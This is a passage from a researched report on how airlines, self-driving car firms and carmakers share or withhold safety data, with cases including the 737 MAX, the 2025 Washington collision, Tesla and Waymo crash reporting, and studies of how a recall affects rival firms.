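
Airlines also share the results of safety audits. In 2003 IATA launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which airlines must pass to become members. Auditors check each airline against common standards for areas such as flying, maintenance and training. The airline must correct every failure to meet a required standard before IATA lists it on a public register, and it must renew its registration regularly.

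The register shows which airlines have passed but gives no scores, so an airline can say that it meets the standard but not that it scored higher than a competitor. Airlines that sell seats on each other's flights used to audit their partners separately, which meant many audits. They can now read a single audit report instead, if the audited airline agrees.

A pass-or-fail audit avoids the false precision of a numbered ranking, but once an airline has passed, the audit gives it little reason to improve further. IATA reports that registered airlines have fewer accidents on average, but that is weak evidence that the audit works. Well-run airlines may be more likely to seek registration, and many fly from countries with better airports and stricter regulators.

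### How much safer has sharing made flying?

In 1997, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate of American airlines by 80% in ten years, and CAST adopted it. Fatality risk fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. CAST then aimed to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025, which would bring it to about 8.5% of its 1998 level.

The pilots' union ALPA, in *How the U.S. airline industry drastically improved air travel safety*, attributes much of the improvement in U.S. airline safety to collaboration through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), though ALPA took part in that work. *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*, a summary based on FAA material, also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. These causes are hard to separate. For example, CAST promoted equipment that warns pilots of high ground, manufacturers improved it, and the FAA made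 it compulsory. To measure CAST's own effect, researchers would need to compare participating airlines with similar ones that had the same aircraft and rules but did not take part.

The worldwide rate of fatal airline accidents fell by about 37% between 2012–2016 and 2021–2025, from one for every 3.5 million flights to one for every 5.6 million, according to IATA figures in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*.

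The second CAST goal is especially hard to judge because fatal crashes are rare, which is also why a single airline's clean record proves little. If a programme cut the expected number of fatal crashes from two a decade to one, the chance of a decade without any would rise only from 14% to 37%.

### What Boeing left out of the 737 MAX manuals

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. It wanted pilots who already flew older 737s to switch without expensive simulator training. It had agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

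The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements, misleading it about when MCAS could operate.

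On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the motor pushing the nose down and landed safely. Their maintenance entry left out important details. The next morning, the same aircraft crashed with another crew, killing 189 people. As with TWA 514, one crew had survived a hazard without adequately warning the next, but this time both crews worked for the same airline.

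Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the crash. Some American pilots then complained through ASRS that the manual had been inadequate. In March 2019, MCAS pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed and killed 157 people.

Boeing had also withheld information about a cockpit alert. The alert, which warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed, was meant to be standard. But because of a software error, it worked only in aircraft fitted with an indicator of the sensor readings, which Boeing sold as an optional extra. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it was not a safety problem and planned to fix it in a later update. It did not tell the FAA or airlines until after the Lion Air crash. Neither aircraft that crashed had a working alert, though it is uncertain whether one would have saved them.

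The shared databases were poorly suited to catching this problem early. Pilots could not report a flaw in software they had never heard of, and the aircraft had made few flights on which a bad sensor could have exposed it. Boeing knew the most, and its commercial reason for saying little was to save airlines the cost of training. Ordinary competition therefore encouraged secrecy even though Boeing was not advertising the MAX as safer than an Airbus.

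Manufacturers send airlines warnings, but that may not be enough. In 2011 Boeing told operators of the MD-11, an older aircraft, about four failures of one part. The same part became a focus of the investigation into a fatal UPS crash in November 2025, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2026).

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit an American Airlines flight, operated by the airline's subsidiary PSA, on its approach to Reagan National. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying a route that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter above the eastern shoreline would have been about 75 feet below an aircraft on the normal glide path.

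Several organisations already had evidence of the danger. ASIAS later counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a commercial aircraft and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, the two aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Many of the more distant encounters may have been legal, with the helicopter pilot watching the other aircraft and keeping clear. But airline pilots had filed 85 ASAP reports of close calls between February 2020 and October 2024.

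ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges in the area, but it relied partly on the most urgent collision alerts, which instruct a pilot to climb or descend. Collision-avoidance systems block these alerts below about 900 feet to avoid false alarms, so the alerts did not capture the danger closest to the runway. By this measure the airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 alerts per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationwide. A less urgent type of alert worked at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record it for monitoring.

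The FAA had radar data that could have filled the gap, but it did not use the data to track close encounters there. PSA belonged to ASIAS but could not see the FAA's radar-based measures, and ASIAS data reached the airline three to six months late. The Army did not belong to ASIAS and did not monitor how its helicopters flew. Its own reporting system contained no reports of near-misses from the area, although a later analysis found that 49% of the flights on the northern part of the route had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

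Helicopter operators often did not know that they had triggered an alert in an airliner. When investigators told one operator, it changed its procedures. In this small case, sharing data led directly to action without any complicated analysis.

Better sharing alone might not have prevented the collision, however, because the FAA's failure was partly that it did not act on warnings it already had. A near-collision in the same area in 2013 led local controllers to propose moving or removing the route. The FAA did neither, and it also rejected their request to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Price (2026) reported that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety problems.

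### American data sharing in 2026

The NTSB recommended that the FAA define what counts as a close encounter, publish a database of them, and promptly tell the operators involved. On 27 January 2026, the day the NTSB's board met to approve its findings, the FAA (2026) announced a reorganisation that includes a single agency-wide safety management system. The FAA has also been adding artificial intelligence to ASIAS to analyse more data, according to its *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout*.

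Government and industry have also formed a new US Aviation Safety Team (USAST), which oversees CAST and the teams for helicopters, drones and private aviation, according to the helicopter association VAI (2026). USAST plans a national register of safety problems that approved users can consult at any time. This could help an airline and a helicopter operator spot a shared hazard sooner. The register would not be open to the public, though the NTSB asked for a public database.

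Progress on the NTSB's 50 recommendations has been slow. In July, NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy wrote that the country was "no closer" to addressing many of the serious gaps (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026). By September, the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Ryan, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’*, 2026). One dispute was over equipment that shows pilots the positions broadcast by nearby aircraft. In the NTSB's simulation, it would have alerted the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision. Homendy told senators that American Airlines had spent around $50,000 per aircraft to install it (FedScoop, *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*).

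On 7 December 2026, congressional negotiators agreed on a bill that would require this equipment and restrict military flights that don't broadcast their position. The bill would also create an office to coordinate between the FAA and the Defense Department, and a panel of experts to review the FAA's safety management, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Congress had not yet voted on it.

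### Does sharing depend on not competing?

Airlines might share less if they competed on safety, because rivals could use their incident reports in advertisements. ASRS and ASIAS reduce this risk by removing company names, which also prevents passengers from using the data to choose an airline.

But the norm against comparing safety in advertisements is not enough to make airlines share safety information. Airlines were already wary of advertising safety in the 1960s, yet United's warning did not reach TWA in 1974. Sharing also did not require airlines to stop competing in other ways. The government controlled fares and routes when TWA 514 crashed, while ASIAS and CAST developed after deregulation had made airlines compete much harder.

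The Washington collision is further evidence that removing competition does not give an organisation the equipment, staff or willingness to learn from its mistakes. Neither the Army nor the FAA competed for passengers, yet neither made good use of the data. PSA, which worked in a competitive industry, took part in ASAP, flight-data monitoring and ASIAS.

Legal protection explains more of the sharing. ASRS addresses a pilot's fear of punishment, and ASAP addresses the fear of discipline by an employer. But the United States introduced protection together with new places to send reports, so their effects are hard to separate. A strong regulator can require reports and sit on the committees that review them, though the FAA's record in Washington shows that a regulator can also miss or ignore a hazard. Independent investigators make some sharing unavoidable because they publish the causes of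 a crash whether or not the airline wants them to.

Airlines also have unusually good reasons to want each other's information. They fly the same types of aircraft to the same airports, so TWA could have used United's experience at Dulles without adapting it. Self-driving car companies, by contrast, each develop their own driving system. A serious crash can also frighten passengers away from other airlines, so helping a competitor avoid one may protect an airline's own business.

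The advertising norm probably helps maintain trust between airlines, but it seems less important than these other conditions. Contributors most need confidence that regulators, courts and competitors will not use their reports against them. A ban on using shared data in advertisements could give them some of that confidence while still letting an airline advertise its training or equipment. No large airline industry has tried combining open competition on safety with strong protection for shared data, so nobody knows how well it would work.

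## Do self-driving car firms share their crash data?

Self-driving car companies promote their safety records but share little crash data beyond what the law requires, whereas airlines pool their incident reports and keep safety out of their advertising.

Driving safely is most of what self-driving firms' software does, so a company whose cars crash less has a better product as well as a better safety reputation. Engineers use crash data to find situations in which the software failed, add similar examples to the data it learns from, and test it again. A company that shares its crash data may therefore help its rivals improve their software.

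### What employees say about sharing

Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half in specialised automated driving, and three also had academic affiliations. The researchers held the interviews by video in 2023, each lasting 50 to 90 minutes, and asked how people handled crash data, what they thought about sharing it, and what they would change. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

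Everyone interviewed saw benefits in sharing. One engineer called it "crazy" how many autonomous cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. The interviewees also thought companies could overcome the usual objections. Most already blurred faces to protect privacy, and their companies had ways to handle very large datasets. The researchers suspected that privacy was sometimes just an excuse for not sharing.

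The interviewees worried more about what a competitor could work out from the data. A crash dataset can reveal:

- how a company defines a dangerous event;
- how it has built its machine-learning systems;
- where its cars tend to fail;
- who might be legally liable.

For example, one team treated a person lying on the ground as a sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. A competitor that saw this label in a shared dataset could copy the idea. Another interviewee said some of their company's data came from unreleased prototype sensors and software.

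The other barrier to sharing was the belief that safety knowledge belongs to the company that paid for it. Many interviewees said that identifying a dangerous situation could take more work than solving it. One company had 600 to 700 people in the United States labelling data. No interviewee reported using crash data from outside their company to design cars. Many believed that their own company was ahead in some part of this work. They may all have been right, but a company that overestimates the value of its data will expect to lose too much by sharing it.

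Sandhaus and colleagues propose separating the knowledge that everyone needs for safety from the knowledge that a company can reasonably keep private. Companies could contribute dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing how their software handles them. For instance, a company might describe a cyclist coming out from behind a bus at dusk but leave out its sensor recordings and labels. Rivals could then test their cars in the same situation. The researchers also suggest common safety tests, help with the cost of preparing data, and rules that specify which information companies must share.

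Universities could act as go-betweens, receiving limited data and publishing what other researchers need. Several interviewees preferred this to sharing with competitors, partly because it would improve their company's reputation. Some companies were also working on federated learning, in which several organisations train a common model without sharing their data with one another. They could all benefit from the improved model, but outsiders could not inspect the crash data used to train it.

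The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, because companies' secrecy made open recruitment difficult. People who agree to such an interview may be more open than their colleagues, so the study could understate the resistance to sharing. It also covers only Western views, and the researchers did not observe anyone at work. The interviews are good evidence of what employees fear, but they can't show whether a competitor would gain much from the data.

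### What American companies must report

NHTSA ordered companies to start reporting crashes in 2021. The order distinguishes between two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a Waymo taxi. A driver-assistance system can both steer and control speed, but a human must keep watching the road. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, as is Tesla's Autopilot. Companies have sometimes put crashes in the wrong category, so NHTSA is working with them to correct the records.

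The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The report is due within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also covers crashes in which a vehicle was towed, and companies must report many minor crashes monthly. Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

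NHTSA publishes most of each report, on the grounds that the police already make such information widely available. A company may ask it to keep three items confidential:

- the version of the automated system;
- whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for;
- the narrative, a written account of what happened.

The company must mark the exact words it wants withheld and explain why, and NHTSA can refuse. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, objects to this exception in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, arguing that the narrative can help researchers understand a crash.

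Unlike aviation's protected incident reports, these reports are used to look for defects that might require a recall. NHTSA also names the company, so a company has little reason to volunteer anything extra. The order does not cover near-misses. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected a suggestion to add them because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to require total mileage, explaining that the order is an early-warning system and not a way to compare companies. Without mileage, the public can't calculate a company's crash rate from its crash count.

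### Tesla's 17 robotaxi crashes

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. For most of the following year, it asked NHTSA to withhold the narrative of every robotaxi crash, while Waymo, Zoox and the other operators published theirs. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" because competitors could use the information to judge its progress, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

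In May 2026, Tesla filed new versions of its reports with all 17 narratives visible. The reports covered crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. Each crash involved a Model Y with a safety monitor on board. Thirteen caused only property damage, and two caused minor injuries.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 |
| Tesla's software hit an object or a parked vehicle | 5 |
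| A remote operator drove the Tesla into an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the road, or a tyre burst on uneven pavement | 2 |

Electrek, which had often criticised Tesla's secrecy, concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault. In several, another driver ran into the back of a stationary Tesla. But in seven of the 17 crashes, either the software or a Tesla operator drove into something, and remote operators are part of Tesla's service too. Tesla also wrote the crash narratives itself.

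The crashes under remote control were new information. In one, the software failed to move the car forward, so an operator took over and drove up a kerb into a metal fence. In the other, an operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Remote staff at other robotaxi services usually advise the software rather than drive the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash, in Houston, that July. Tesla does not say how often its operators take over, so outsiders cannot calculate how risky remote driving is.

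Competitors could learn from the narratives that Tesla's software may have trouble with small or unusual obstacles, since it had hit a chain, a trailer hitch and an electrical pole. But a few sentences about a scraped mirror do not reveal how Tesla trains the software or what it changed afterwards. The interviewees' fears about full datasets are much more plausible than Tesla's fears about these narratives.

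Keeping the narratives secret may even have hurt Tesla, because the public saw the number of crashes grow without learning that other drivers had caused many of them. Tesla seems to have kept publishing the narratives since May. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* includes a summary of a September 2026 incident in Dallas, in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care.

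The missing mileage is still a problem. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counted eight crashes in about the first two months of Tesla's Cybercab service. Whether that is a lot depends on how far the cars had driven and who caused the crashes.

### Tesla's driver-assistance crashes

The May release did not include crashes involving Autopilot or FSD. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports of driver-assistance crashes, about 85% of the industry's total, and has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla's large share is not necessarily a bad sign, because its customers probably drive the most miles with such systems.

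Journalists have tried to identify individual crashes from the public part of each report, which still gives the city, month, time, vehicle type and speed before the crash. Lambert compares these details with local news stories. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more deadly crashes that this investigation had identified. The records show that the system was on shortly before or during each crash, but not whether it caused the crash. The narrative might help to establish the cause.

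On 16 June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it allowed Tesla to withhold these details. In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they pointed out that NHTSA can reject a company's claim of confidentiality. NHTSA had said in May that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, but that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential.

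### How Waymo supports its safety claims

Waymo publishes more than NHTSA requires. Its public data include the miles its cars have driven and a list of crashes with their federal report numbers. A researcher can look up the narrative of a crash, check how Waymo classified it, and recalculate the crash rate.

Waymo claims 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles, or about 3.1 fewer per million miles. The difference in its figures up to March 2026 was 3.2, so the advantage has changed little as the service has grown.

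Waymo's researchers also publish their comparisons in scientific journals. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues reported in *Traffic Injury Prevention* on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Reviewers can question the method, but the researchers work for Waymo, so outside analyses are still important.

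One weakness of such comparisons is that Waymo's cars are newer than the average car. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims to account for this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The age of the cars therefore explained little of the difference. Claims are also a useful check because people have a financial reason to file them. But Waymo co-wrote the study, so it was not fully independent.

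### What critics say about Tesla's statistics

Tesla also uses safety statistics in its marketing. Its finance chief reportedly said a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, showed a chart with the figure "85% less crashes". These figures are about how FSD drives, whereas Tesla's earlier dispute with NHTSA was about how well its cars protect people in a crash.

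On 28 May 2026, Reuters published an investigation of Tesla's figures by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy. Markey and Blumenthal drew on it in their letter. They wrote that Tesla counted crashes in its own cars in which an airbag went off, but compared them with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. The federal category includes many less serious crashes. The effect is:

apparent advantage = true advantage × (human tow-away crashes / human airbag crashes)

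Suppose human drivers have three tow-away crashes for every airbag crash. A Tesla that was no safer than any other car would then appear three times as safe. Federal figures for airbag crashes were available, so Tesla could have made a direct comparison.

The letter also criticises Tesla for comparing its cars with all cars on American roads. The average American car is much older than the average Tesla and has fewer modern safety features, so some of the difference may not be due to FSD.

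Another criticism is about how Tesla counts crashes when the driver takes over just beforehand. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes over ten seconds before hitting it, NHTSA requires a report but Tesla leaves the crash out of its statistics. However, a longer window also includes some crashes that the driver caused after switching the system off. NHTSA says 30 seconds allows for the handover and for drivers who are unsure whether the system is on. Tesla could answer the criticism by publishing results for both windows.

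Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communication systems can prevent it from recording some events. The senators see this as a particular problem for severe crashes, which are the most likely to destroy the equipment that reports them.

| | Waymo | Tesla's FSD, according to its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes compared | The same kind for Waymo and human drivers | Airbag crashes with tow-away crashes |
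| Human-driven cars | Cars in the same areas; recent models in one study | All cars in the United States |
| Driver takes over before the crash | Does not arise, because the car has no driver | Crash counts only within five seconds |
| Public crash narratives | Yes | Almost none |

The letter contains no reply from Tesla. The senators asked NHTSA whether it had checked the figures, though NHTSA had already said that marketing was outside the scope of its review of the reporting order. Tesla has continued to advertise FSD's safety. In November it claimed nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. The errors critics describe would make FSD look safer than it is, but they don't prove it is more dangerous than a human driver.

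### What Cruise left out in 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by GM, promoted its safety even more bluntly. In the summer of 2023, it declared in newspaper advertisements that humans were terrible drivers. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

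Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although its staff knew about it. The company also showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging. The law firm Cruise later hired to investigate said the company had meant to let regulators see the full video for themselves, but internet problems disrupted the meetings and staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to mislead them.

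California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate settlement with prosecutors, a $500,000 fine for submitting a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing its cost and growing competition. A full account would have made clear that Cruise had not caused the first collision, but leaving out the worst part gave regulators a reason to doubt everything else the company told them.

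### Why did Waymo publish and Tesla withhold?

Waymo, Tesla and Cruise all wanted customers to think of them as safe, but they handled their crash data very differently. Competition alone can't explain the difference, because GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota also compete with Tesla, and they let NHTSA publish almost all of their narratives of driver-assistance crashes.

Waymo may publish more than Tesla partly because it has more to gain. It has driven enough miles to show a large reduction in crashes, and detailed data make that claim more convincing. Tesla's robotaxi service was new and small, so even a good record would have proved little. If this is the main reason, Waymo might publish less if its record got worse, and Tesla might publish more as its record improved. But Tesla also withheld narratives that would have cleared it of blame, so its secrecy looks more like a general policy than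 a way to hide only bad news.

The companies also sell different things. Waymo operates its own cars and needs passengers and local officials to accept driverless cars. Tesla sells most of its driver-assistance software to car owners, who remain responsible for watching the road. When such a car crashes, the owner and Tesla may dispute fault in court, and a detailed public narrative of the crash could become evidence. This might explain why Tesla released 17 robotaxi narratives but not the thousands about driver assistance.

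Waymo also gives away little that would help a competitor. Its crash rates and narratives do not include the labelled sensor data that Sandhaus and colleagues' interviewees most wanted to protect.

NHTSA plans to turn its crash-reporting order into a permanent regulation. The regulation could require companies to report mileage and stop them from withholding entire crash narratives. This would make their safety claims easier to check without forcing them to share the data they use to train their software.

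## When does sharing safety knowledge pay, and when is it collusion?

Volvo let other carmakers use a seat belt design they could already see in its cars, and Waymo publishes crash rates that reveal little about its software, so neither gave up much of its lead. A firm that would lose more by sharing also has to consider how a rival's accident would affect its own business.

### A simple rule

Suppose a firm knows how to prevent a certain kind of accident and its rival does not. As an illustration, the firm gains by sharing what it knows when

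*R* + *d*(*c* − *g*) > *L*

Here *R* is the credit the firm gets for sharing, *d* is the fall in the rival's chance of an accident, and *L* is the value of the lead the firm gives up. If the rival had an accident, the firm would lose *c* through spillover and gain *g* through switching.

The middle term is the difference between the firm's expected loss without sharing and with it. If the rival's chance of an accident is *p*, the firm expects to lose *p*(*c* − *g*). Sharing lowers the chance to *p* − *d*, which saves the firm *d*(*c* − *g*). When *g* is larger than *c*, the saving is negative because the firm would have profited from the accident.

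Let *R* = 5, *d* = 0.05, *c* = 400, *g* = 100 and *L* = 10, with amounts in millions of dollars. The left side is 5 + 0.05 × (400 − 100) = 20, which is more than 10, so the firm shares. If customers switch more readily and *g* is 450, the left side is 5 + 0.05 × (400 − 450) = 2.5, which is less than 10, so the firm withholds.

With these numbers, the firm stops gaining from sharing once *g* reaches 300. Between 300 and 400 it withholds even though the accident would hurt it, because the expected saving from sharing is smaller than the value of the lead it would lose. The size of *d* also matters. If sharing cut the rival's risk by one in a thousand instead of one in twenty, the saving in the first case would fall from $15 million to $300,000, and the firm would withhold.

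Competing on safety can make a firm more or less willing to share what it knows. Customers who compare firms on safety are more likely to switch after an accident, which raises *g*, and a safety lead that wins sales raises *L*. But these customers may also give a firm more credit for sharing, as Volvo assumes when it publicizes its patent. Airlines don't compare their safety in public, which probably keeps both *g* and *L* low.

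### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't account for free riding. Suppose three firms would each save $15 million if a fourth became safer, but only one of the three has the knowledge to make that happen. Sharing it would cost that firm $20 million and bring it no credit, so it would keep the knowledge to itself, even though the three would save $45 million in total. If they split the cost, each would pay about $6.7 million and come out ahead. This is one reason for competitors to pool what they know.

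Firms also deal with each other repeatedly. In the case where the firm withheld, sharing would have left it $7.5 million worse off than withholding. It would share if it expected knowledge worth more than that from its rival in return. But it would need some way to tell whether the rival was holding back, which is difficult when only the rival knows what it has found.

Sharing safety knowledge can also expose a company to legal costs. *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (Garber and Adams, 1998) includes a verdict's effects on other cases among the costs of a lawsuit. A company may face dozens of claims over the same alleged defect, and losing one trial can make the rest more expensive to settle and prompt new claims. A document that warns competitors about a hazard could help plaintiffs show that the company knew of it. But if the company keeps quiet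 and the hazard injures someone, a jury may judge the silence more harshly.

Regulators can change the calculation too. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, used the Ford Pinto, a small car with a vulnerable fuel tank, to estimate what a company gains by selling 1.5 million defective cars. In 1981 dollars, skipping the repair and launching early brought in between $28.9 million and $54.6 million. Lawsuits cost $23.6 million to $33.6 million, which still left the company $5.3 million to $21.0 million ahead. The expected gain after allowing for a recall is

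*G* = *I* − *P* × *C*

where *I* is that remaining income, *P* the chance of a recall and *C* its cost, which they put at $33.8 million to $150.8 million. The company loses money only if *P* is greater than *I*/*C*. Depending on which estimates one combines, that threshold can be as low as 3.5% or as high as 62%. A company that expects the regulator to force a recall anyway has less reason to hide the defect.

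### What recalls do to rival carmakers

The rule depends heavily on whether *c* is larger than *g*. Studies of air crashes found evidence of both spillover and switching. Research on cars has mostly looked at recalls, in which a manufacturer calls cars back to repair a defect, and, like the air-crash studies, it measures abnormal share returns around the announcement. A rival's share price shows only the net effect, *g* − *c*.

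According to Stephan's (2018) undergraduate thesis, *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) studied 63 car recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* and found that the recalling company's shares fell by 2.48% over 11 trading days. The loss was greater than the direct cost of the recall, and competitors' shares also fell significantly. That would mean competitors lost more from spillover than they gained from customers switching to them, so a carmaker would have a reason to help its rivals avoid recalls.

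Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the same data in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. Some recalls had happened so close together that the effects of one could distort the measurement of another. Only 29 recalls remained after the researchers corrected the data and removed the overlaps. The average fall for these was 0.31%, which could easily be chance, and the researchers found no significant effect on competitors.

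Bromiley and Marcus tried to isolate recalls that would have surprised investors. They identified 147 major recalls in four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983, then dropped any that The Wall Street Journal had hinted at earlier. For the remaining 91, shares fell by 0.64% over two days but rose by 1.11% about a week later, a rebound the researchers admit may be an anomaly. The losses were significant only in 1977–78, when the regulator was enforcing the rules vigorously and Chrysler was at risk of bankruptcy. Shares rose in about 40% of cases.

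| Study | Recalls | Effect on the recalling company's shares | Effect on rivals' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63, cars | −2.48% over 11 days | Significant losses |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29, cars | −0.31% over 11 days, not significant | None found |
| Bromiley and Marcus | 91, cars | −0.64% over two days, then a rebound | Not measured |
| Stephan | 201, cars | None found | Not measured |

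Stephan looked only at recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles between 1980 and 2016, and suggests that investors expect recalls and already allow for them in the share price. By contrast, Brad Barber and Masako Darrough found notable average losses for shareholders in a study of three American and three Japanese carmakers, according to UC Davis' *Study Says Japanese Cars Have Better Reliability Than U.S. Cars*.

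A larger sample gives some support to Jarrell and Peltzman's finding on rivals. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013), in *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain*, collected 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and other goods from 2006 to 2010. The recalling companies' shares fell by an average of 1.72% over 11 days, or about $286 million, and those of their main suppliers by 1.23%. Rivals' shares fell slightly, and tended to fall further when the recalling company's did, as one would expect if investors feared new rules or a loss of trust in the whole type of product. But the sample includes goods as different from cars as toys and peanut butter, so the effect on rival carmakers could be different.

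When a study finds no effect on rivals, spillover and switching may both be negligible, or they may be large and cancel out. Data on what customers say and buy can help separate the two effects. *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media* (Borah and Tellis, 2016) tracked online comments about 48 car models from four brands during a series of recalls. Complaints about one model led to more complaints about others. According to the American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press*, a 1% increase in concerns about a rival's model reduced a model's sales revenue by about $3.8 million a month. The effect was most likely when the criticised brand was dominant or when both brands came from the same country.

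Carmakers still sometimes bet that buyers will switch brands after a rival's recall. When Toyota recalled cars over faulty accelerator pedals in 2010, GM offered buyers incentives, saying it wanted to give people peace of mind. As Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) point out, some of the GM brands that advertised heavily at the time used the same pedal. The fault could have damaged GM's own reputation if buyers had looked more closely.

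### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

The clearest evidence of spillover between carmakers comes from an emissions scandal. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Other German carmakers, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz, could have gained American customers who no longer wanted a Volkswagen, or suffered if people thought of German engineering as a single brand.

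Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups changed over the same period:

effect = change for other German makers − change for comparison makers

For instance, if sales by the other German makers had fallen by 10% while sales by similar makers elsewhere rose by 5%, the estimated effect would be a fall of 15 percentage points. Subtracting the change in the other makers' sales removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a weaker economy. The researchers also built a model of demand, which uses buyers' choices and the prices they faced to estimate how much they valued each car.

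They estimated that the scandal reduced buyers' valuation of other German makers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6%. For those makers, *c* was therefore much larger than *g*. A loss of about $2,000 in value could cut sales by a third only if many buyers saw other cars as close substitutes, so some of them presumably switched to Japanese or American brands. A brand such as Lexus could therefore have gained from the same scandal that hurt BMW.

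Both numbers depend on the comparison group. If something else had turned buyers away from German cars in late 2015, both would include that effect as well as the Volkswagen scandal's. The scandal was also a deliberate deception, and BMW had no safety knowledge that would have stopped Volkswagen from cheating. This means *d* in the rule would have been close to zero, so even a very large spillover would have given BMW little reason to share.

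The study suggests that firms have the most to gain from helping rivals that the public sees as similar to them, because accidents at those rivals should worry them most. Airlines that fly the same aircraft are one example, and firms that sell similar AI systems may be another.

### The smog agreement

Competitors that pool their knowledge give up the lead they might have gained from it. They may then find it convenient to agree that none of them will try to get ahead. In January 1969, the US Justice Department accused America's carmakers of making such an agreement about pollution controls.

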